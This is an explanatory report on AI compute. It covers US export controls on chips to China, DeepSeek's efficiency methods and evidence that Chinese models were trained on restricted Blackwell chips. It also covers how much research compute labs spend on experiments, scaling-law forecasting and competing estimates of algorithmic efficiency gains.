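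For four years the rules also had a large gap, because they controlled where chips were located but not who used them over the internet. BIS addressed this on 16 November 2026. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

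The United States has enforced its export controls less strictly than they are written. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its Entity List since October 2025. American firms need a licence to supply companies on that list. According to AsiaOne, the department had also held off on listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

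### How DeepSeek stretched its chips

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and released it in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's engineers reduced the arithmetic, memory and communication the model needed.

The largest reduction in arithmetic came from a mixture-of-experts design. In a "dense" language model, every parameter is used to process every token (a word or part of a word). V3 keeps most of its parameters in separate blocks called experts, and in each layer a small routing network sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so it needs about 18 times less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size. A dense model that large would be more capable,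 so the reduction is smaller when comparing models of equal quality. The chips must also still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

V3 also needs less memory for long texts. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 stores each entry in compressed form and reconstructs the details when needed. This cuts the cache by up to 93.3%, so the same memory can hold up to 15 times as much text.

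DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in training in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. To limit rounding errors, which could have accumulated over trillions of tokens, the engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale, kept sensitive parts such as attention and routing at higher precision, and added up the results in 32 bits, as the survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in a 16-bit run.

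The experts were spread over many machines, so tokens had to cross the network to reach them. On DeepSeek's cluster this took about as long as the arithmetic, so a chip that calculated and then waited would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, processed one small batch while the data for another was travelling, so calculation and communication together took little longer than either alone. In exchange, each chip set aside 20 of its 132 cores for communication, and DualPipe kept two copies of the model's parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that a later version of the schedule needs only one copy.

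V3's whole training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives a cost of $5.6 million. This covers only the training compute. It leaves out salaries, data, and all the earlier research and trial runs that led to the design, though many news reports in January 2025 treated it as the cost of building V3. At $30,000 a chip, buying 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million, before networking and buildings.

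### V4 and its rivals

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it keeps V3's mixture-of-experts design and its method of predicting several tokens at once, but removes V3's limit on how many machines a token's experts could sit on. The limit had reduced network traffic, so DeepSeek's engineers redesigned how they divide work between chips to keep training efficient without it. Faster links between chips would also have made the limit less necessary.

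The next version saves more computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a component called Engram. It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes and only 8 billion for each token it reads, because most of the prompt skips the second half of the network. V3 used 37 billion in both cases, so when a user submits a long document and wants a short answer, the new model does over three-quarters less arithmetic than V3.

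DeepSeek now has strong competitors in China, such as Moonshot AI with Kimi K3 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think these two models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they believe nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

### Huawei's chips

Chinese developers can also use domestic processors, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and increases the risk of defects. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40% of Huawei's advanced AI chips were usable. At that yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers as it would at 80% to deliver the same number of chips.

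Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C processors so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time, but drew almost four times the power. That trade-off is reasonable for a country with ample electricity and few advanced chips. DeepSeek's techniques for running models on H800s also carry over to Huawei's hardware, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* treats them as a guide.

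Memory is harder to replace because SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and American export rules have covered their sales to China since December 2024. Huawei could use stacks it had bought earlier, but its later output depends on how soon Chinese manufacturers such as ChangXin can make enough of their own. Better processor yields at SMIC would not help much without enough memory.

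### How far behind are they?

The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight (anyone can download their parameters), while the leading American models are closed, so researchers often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of China's position. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

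Epoch AI's data also include rough estimates of training compute, which give a better idea of what the Chinese developers achieved.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Feb 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | Alibaba | Jul 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
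| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Dec 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Jan 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, R1 matched its score with about an eighth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months after that model's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the comparison with Claude is firmer, though every score is uncertain by several points. Part of the reduction in compute came from better methods available to everyone. But OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-120b, used about as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3 and scored five points lower, which suggests that the Chinese developers were unusually good at training models of this scale.

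Tests of hacking skill show a slightly longer lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. But at list prices, a full attempt with V4-Pro cost only $1.19, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

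Estimates from other tests differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 on another general index. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It also warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap on private benchmarks look too large. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The lag could therefore be about four months on general benchmarks and much longer on the hardest tasks.

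None of these figures isolates the effect of the chip restrictions. They compare open models with closed ones, which does not separate developers by their access to chips, since Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and OpenAI has released open ones. They also count from release dates, and developers may hold back a finished model for months. Chinese companies may lag for reasons unrelated to chips, such as smaller budgets. Above all, the comparison is valid only if Chinese developers had no chips beyond those the rules allowed.

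### Compute and ideas from elsewhere

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2022, before the export rules took effect. Chinese companies could then legally buy H800s for about a year, and H20s for most of the time after that. V3's training run is therefore better evidence of what developers can do with slower links between chips than of what they can do without good processors.

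Chinese developers also got chips from smugglers. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that trade figures were consistent with more than $3 billion in advanced chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, nearly fifty times the number used to train DeepSeek's V3.

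The best evidence that Chinese developers have used forbidden chips is in their models' published parameters. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends on how many processing cores it has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, have 132, while its newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China, have 148 or 152. Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, 2026) recovered traces of these starting numbers from the parameters. Six models released since April 2026, including both versions of V4 and Kimi K3, matched Blackwell. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

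The traces show which chips created the starting numbers, but not where those chips were. The same chips probably did the training. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that renting Blackwells in another country seems to have been legal at the time. DePue's team estimates, with little confidence, that V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, in a cluster that would cost $200–300 million. At the team's price of $70,000 a chip, that would buy about 3,000 to 4,000 chips. If each chip can do as much arithmetic as 2.5 H800s, such a cluster would be roughly four to five times as powerful as the one that trained V3.

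Chinese developers also drew on research that other companies had paid for. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't first have to build a model that can produce them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. A model can easily learn skills that appear in the stronger model's ordinary answers, but closed models often refuse to demonstrate an attack.

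A follower benefits from knowing what works, even without copying another model's answers. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could become much better at mathematics and programming if it learned to reason at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which also reasons at length. DeepSeek still had to work out the method, but it didn't have to spend compute finding out whether the idea was worth pursuing.

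Most of these advantages make adaptation look more effective than it was. If DeepSeek trained V4 on rented Blackwells and used Claude's answers as some of its training data, V4's performance is weak evidence of what the company could do with only the chips American policy intended it to have.

### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

DeepSeek's engineering only partly supports some observers' argument that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become efficient, much as the oil shocks of the 1970s encouraged energy-saving technology. The rules slowed the H800's links inside a machine, but DualPipe mainly hides delays between machines, where American clusters of H100s used the same kind of network. Google researchers were developing mixture-of-experts language models years before the controls, and gpt-oss-120b also uses that design. Any company that pays for compute has reason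 to want such savings. American developers may have achieved equal or larger savings, but they publish far less about their methods.

Chinese developers describe limited access to chips as a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to its smaller amount of training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research.

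Chinese companies' efforts to get more chips support their executives' complaints about a lack of compute, even though executives who want the controls lifted have a motive to complain. Companies with a good substitute for compute would not try so hard to get more. Alibaba sought permission to buy about 950,000 chips and received it for 75,000. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

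A chip shortage can push a company toward efficient methods and still hold it back, because a better method also lets the company do more with each additional chip. The November 2026 rule could help separate the two effects. If it does cut off rented Blackwells and the lag stays near four months through 2027, efficient methods and imitation must account for most of China's success. If the lag grows to a year, that would suggest access to foreign chips had mattered more than the engineering.

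## How much does AI research depend on compute for experiments, and can experiments be made cheaper?

DeepSeek's published cost for V3 left out the trial runs that led to the design. Most developers don't disclose what they spend on such runs, but the few available figures suggest it is several times the cost of the final training run.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated from figures OpenAI had shown to investors that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, not counting what it spent on serving customers. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive, with 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip per hour, running 65,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $370 million.

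OpenAI's final training runs cost a total of about $500 million, or roughly 10% of its R&D compute spending, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The R&D total is uncertain because the investors' figures spread part of the research cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it was three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%.

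Denain and Wu made similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's larger share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

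Research's share of spending overstates its share of the arithmetic, because chips sit idle more often during research than during final training runs, while researchers debug code or wait for the next job. If research used its chips half as efficiently as final runs do, a final run with 10% of the spending would do 18% of the arithmetic. The other 90% of OpenAI's spending also paid for generating synthetic training data, so not all of it went to experiments.

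The Allen Institute for AI avoided some of these problems by measuring its own chips. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 82% of them, not counting data generation, compared with about half for an earlier series of models with a simpler training process. Olmo 3 has at least six training stages, and researchers have to tune each one. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text, and 97.5% in mid-training, which uses a smaller set of carefully chosen data.

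Unfamiliar designs need even more trial and error. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Design and tuning took 71% of the compute, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations, in which researchers remove one component and train again to see whether it mattered. In total, Moshi's fairly standard language component used 6.5 times as much compute as its final training run, while the main speech model, a new kind of system, used about 40 times as much as its final run.

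| Developer | What the figure covers | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | R&D compute spending, 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | R&D compute spending, October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | R&D compute spending, July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | GPU-hours for Olmo 3 | 17.8% |
| Kyutai | GPU-hours for Moshi | under 4% |

AI agents now use some of the compute that could go to experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning models that write code for its own staff, grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.1% to 10% would have cut the compute left for other research by about a tenth, while a rise from 0.01% to 1% would have cut it by only about 1%. OpenAI cautions that these adoption figures don't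 measure research progress.

### What the experiments test

In a typical experiment, researchers train the same model with and without a change and compare the results. They might connect the model's layers in a new way, put more computer code in the training data, or reward different answers in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model practises tasks and learns from its score.

Researchers need experimental training runs because no theory can predict from a model's design how capable it will be once trained. Training adjusts billions of numbers that all affect one another, and two changes that each help on their own may not help together. Theory can explain some results afterwards and rule out some bad settings in advance. Beyond that, researchers rely on patterns from earlier experiments, which may not hold at untested model sizes.

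Some improvements need hardly any experimental compute. If an engineer finds a faster way to do the same calculation, a short test can confirm that the answers match and the program runs faster. But a new architecture changes what the model learns, so testing it requires training a model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most with work such as speeding up inference, where checking a result takes few resources.

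### How many large experiments can a laboratory afford?

Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments with a simple formula:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

E is the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, and x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. If research compute equals training compute and only full-sized tests are informative, x is 1 and the laboratory can run one experiment. If a test a thousandth of the size gives the same information, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 experiments.

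OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Suppose its research compute also triples while its largest training run grows fivefold. If experiments stay the same size relative to the largest run, OpenAI can run 40% fewer of them. To run as many as before, researchers would have to get the same information from experiments 40% smaller relative to the largest run. After three such years, OpenAI could run only 22% as many experiments as it did originally, and experiments would have to be 4.6 times smaller relative to the largest run to make up for it.

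A lab can avoid this decline by not enlarging its biggest training run. OpenAI did this in 2025. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, so the ratio of R&D compute to final-run compute rose by at least 80%. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it had worked out how to scale up post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

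The level of the ratio of research compute to training compute is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If everything outside the final training runs counts as research, OpenAI's ratio that year was about nine. A constant error wouldn't affect the trend in E, but a change in the true ratio over the years would undermine their finding that researchers and near-frontier experiments are strong complements.

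Experiments may not have to grow with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and could get better at it. If useful experiments stayed the same size, a laboratory with three times the research compute could run three times as many, however large its final training run became.

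### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers measure a language model's errors with its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. As training compute grows, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve towards a floor. A scaling law is a formula for that curve, for example:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and researchers choose the floor, a and b to fit the results of small runs. They can then use the formula to estimate the loss of a run they haven't done. The table shows invented results for two training methods.

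| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| 10²¹ | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 10²⁴ (predicted) | 1.87 | 1.81 |

With method A, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.30, and the next lowers it by 0.21, or 70% as much. If the gain keeps shrinking at that rate, the next three tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, to 1.87. Method B starts with a higher loss but improves faster, and by the same calculation it has the lower loss at 10²⁴ FLOP. The six small runs together use about 0.2% of the compute of one large run. A laboratory that tried only the two smallest sizes and picked the method with the lower loss would have dropped the better one.

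The forecast is much less certain than the measurements behind it. If chance had raised method A's third loss from 2.19 to 2.20, its predicted loss would have been 1.92, and the predicted gap between the methods would have almost doubled. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by repeating small runs or adding a medium-sized one, though both reduce the compute saved.

A fair comparison also needs the right settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The best learning rate for a small model is often too high for a large one, so a developer may have to search again at each size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, found a way to scale a model's starting values and learning rates with its width so that the best settings stay nearly the same. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters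 and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model, whereas each setting tried at full size would have required a full training run. The settings transfer most reliably when only the width changes. A much longer run or different data may require a new search.

Small models can't do many of the tasks that developers care about, so researchers use easier proxy tasks. If small models solve none of the problems in a hard mathematics test, researchers can't use the scores to tell which training data works better. They can instead measure the probability a model gives to the correct solution, which may rise long before the model can find that solution. For a coding agent, they might test ten-minute repairs instead of projects that take days. A proxy is useful only if it ranks methods the same way as the real task, so researchers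 have to run both occasionally to check.

### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can save the most compute on their largest experiments. In Moshi's development, 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute. An average run in that group used more than 50 times as much as an average run outside it, so cancelling hundreds of small tests would have saved very little.

Researchers can save compute by stopping unpromising runs early. Suppose a team wants to compare 16 versions of a model, each of which takes one machine 16 days to train. Training them all to the end would take 256 machine-days. If the team drops the worse half of the remaining versions after two, four and eight days, only two versions run to the end and the total is 80 machine-days. But the team may drop a method that starts slowly and finishes well. Better monitoring would also catch broken runs sooner, but debugging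 and failed runs took only about 14% of Moshi's compute, so eliminating them would have freed enough compute for only about 16% more of the other work.

Better experimental design can extract more information from the same number of runs. To test seven changes, researchers could run the original model once and each change once, for eight runs, but each comparison would use only two runs. If they instead switch the changes on and off in a balanced pattern across the eight runs, each change is on in four and off in four, so every run contributes to all seven comparisons. Testing one change at a time would take four copies of each run, or 32 in all, to reach the same precision. The results from the balanced pattern are misleading if the changes strongly affect one another.

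Choosing better ideas also reduces the number of experiments needed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. If one idea in ten works and a model discards half of the failures before testing without losing any successes, a laboratory needs 5.5 tests per success on average instead of ten. A real model would also discard some good ideas, perhaps the most unusual ones.

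Faster training code, like better algorithms, raises E only if it helps experiments more than final runs. Experiments probably have more room for improvement, since they use chips less efficiently. If experiments ran at 30% of their chips' peak speed instead of 20%, the laboratory could run 50% more of them with the same chips.

In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of chips produced answers and another used them to update the model. Even after a lot of engineering to reduce waste, the second group was idle about 75% of the time, because producing the answers took roughly eight times as long as updating the model. Morrison and colleagues estimate that one scheduling method, which immediately replaces each finished answer with a new one, had already prevented 54% waste.

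### How far have AI systems sped up training code?

Training code is a good subject for AI research agents because a computer can time a program automatically. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the models build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that operation 23% faster and reduced total training time by 1%. Whitfill and Wu give this as an example of AI helping to improve AI.

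Making the operation 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, which means the operation took up about 5% of training time. Even eliminating that time entirely would have saved no more than 5%. A 1% saving is worth about $4 million on a $400 million run, but it barely changes how many experiments a laboratory can run. The result also doesn't show that the method could find a better architecture, because testing each candidate would require a training run.

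Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups on an internal test in *When AI builds itself* (2026). In the test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

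The test shows rapid progress at a well-defined programming task, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The code in the test leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years tuning the code for large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast. Further savings would have to come from doing less arithmetic, and researchers would then have to check that the model still learned just as well.

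OpenAI's results are uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.1% on a test of writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, up from 29.3% for GPT-5.5. On a test named after NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, Sol scored 9.69%, up from 2.65% for GPT-5.5, but the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%. OpenAI also says Sol autonomously made several efficiency improvements to the company's systems. Those improvements reduce the compute used for inference, which could free chips for experiments but wouldn't reduce the compute each experiment needs.

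### Where small runs mislead

Some training methods help small models much more than large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of updating a model's parameters during training. The best new methods trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the usual method, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. A lab that tested only the smaller size would have greatly overestimated the benefit for its largest models.

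Other methods show little benefit until the model is large. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Researchers can detect such a trend by testing several sizes, as in the example of methods A and B, but only if the smallest runs are large enough for it to appear.

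Scaling laws can be wrong. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded from small runs that developers with more compute should use most of it to build larger models and add relatively little data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier experiments, which had not adjusted the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about as much training compute.

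A model's usefulness can also jump suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 60% per step, it succeeds about six times in 1,000, a difference that a short test would probably miss. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. A method that makes every step a little more reliable may therefore appear useless in a small model but be very valuable in a large one.

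Reinforcement learning is especially hard to study with little compute, because a small model that never completes a task gets no reward to learn from. Researchers can give it easier tasks, but the method that works best on those may not work best on hard ones. Long answers also add to the compute needed. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, and researchers can't simply shorten the answers, because part of the purpose was for the models to learn to use long chains of reasoning. AI agents that use software tools could need far more tokens for each attempt. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours across the Olmo 3 project, and over 90% of that went to development.

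Most scaling laws for reinforcement learning are unpublished, as Cunningham and colleagues observe. One exception is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for which Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training and successfully predicted the results of a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that some methods level off at a lower score than others, so the method that learns fastest at first isn't always the best. Their work suggests that reinforcement learning can become more predictable, but finding the scaling laws takes a lot of compute.

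### The limit of calendar time

Large training runs can take three months or more, and experiments that use less compute don't shorten them. Extra chips help only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. More chips can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the additional data hardly improves the step.

If each training run takes three months and builds on the results of the last, a developer can train at most four models a year. It could train several at once, but none of them could benefit from what researchers learned from the others. Smaller experiments have the same problem. Ten one-week experiments take a week if a laboratory has enough chips to run them together, but ten weeks if each result determines what to try next.

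Chan and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. More efficient training methods would let a model reach a given level of performance sooner, and developers could keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, raised Olmo 3's scores on instruction-following tests by 8 to 13 points over the previous stage of training, and its scores on complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points.

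Repeating post-training takes much less compute than training a new model. Training the shared base model of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, while the final post-training of its reasoning version took 97,000, or about 9% as much. This advantage largely disappears when researchers have to develop a new method each time. If development takes 92% of the total compute, as it did for parts of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, developing and running a new method would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the final training of the base model.

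A developer could therefore release improved versions every few weeks while it prepares the next base model, as long as it mostly reuses methods that already work. Chan and colleagues are unsure how far this can go. Architecture changes usually require a new pretraining run, so they would still take months to reach a finished model.

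## Can better algorithms make up for slower growth in compute?

Training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and that can't continue indefinitely. When their growth slows, progress will depend more on how fast developers learn to get the same performance with less compute. Published estimates of this efficiency gain range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Measuring efficiency

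Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency against a fixed level of capability, such as the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match that loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. On average, the time fell about 2.5-fold a year, or by half every nine months.

Training a model to match GPT-2 is now cheap enough that people can test many ideas at that size, but the results may not carry over to frontier models. Training time also falls when engineers make the same calculation run faster. A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can reason or use software.

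Researchers measure algorithmic progress from records of released models, because nobody retrains frontier models with old methods for this purpose. Some find the models that reached a given score with the least training compute, plot that compute against release date and fit a line. Others use all the models to fit a statistical relationship between capability, training compute and release date. Both approaches need figures for training compute, which companies rarely publish.

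A trend line drawn through so few data points can be implausibly steep. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million times a year. The difference in compute is probably due more to differences between OpenAI and xAI than to progress during that month.

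### Why the estimates disagree

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining became about three times as efficient each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5 times a year using a different measure of capability, the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues estimated from two families of open models that ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They credited better algorithms with the growth in actual horizons that increased compute could not explain.

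The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The analysis fits a separate line for each capability level, and a weighted average of the lines gives progress of 60× per year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Stated range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
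| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× | Time horizons, with some post-training |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | Many benchmarks, mostly pretraining |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | All training |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× | Cheapest model to reach each level |

The ranges overlap enough that a true rate of four or five would fit all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds more disagreement about this rate than about any other input to a model of automated AI research.

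The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses the gains from teaching models to reason at length. The later ones capture some of those gains, but developers publish so little about their post-training compute that nobody can measure these gains properly. Ho's figure of 10 is a personal judgement meant to include them.

MIRI measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. Developers catching up to others can use less compute by distilling a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation wouldn't have helped anyone build the first model of that quality. However, some of the studies try to exclude distilled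 models and still find very fast progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

The statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimated rate of progress over time may include gains specific to those developers. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could give a rate as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, or somewhat faster.

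*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, argues that the several estimates near three measure different things, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. One tracks the cost of running a finished model, which falls when developers distil large models into small ones. Distillation frees inference compute but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a better frontier model.

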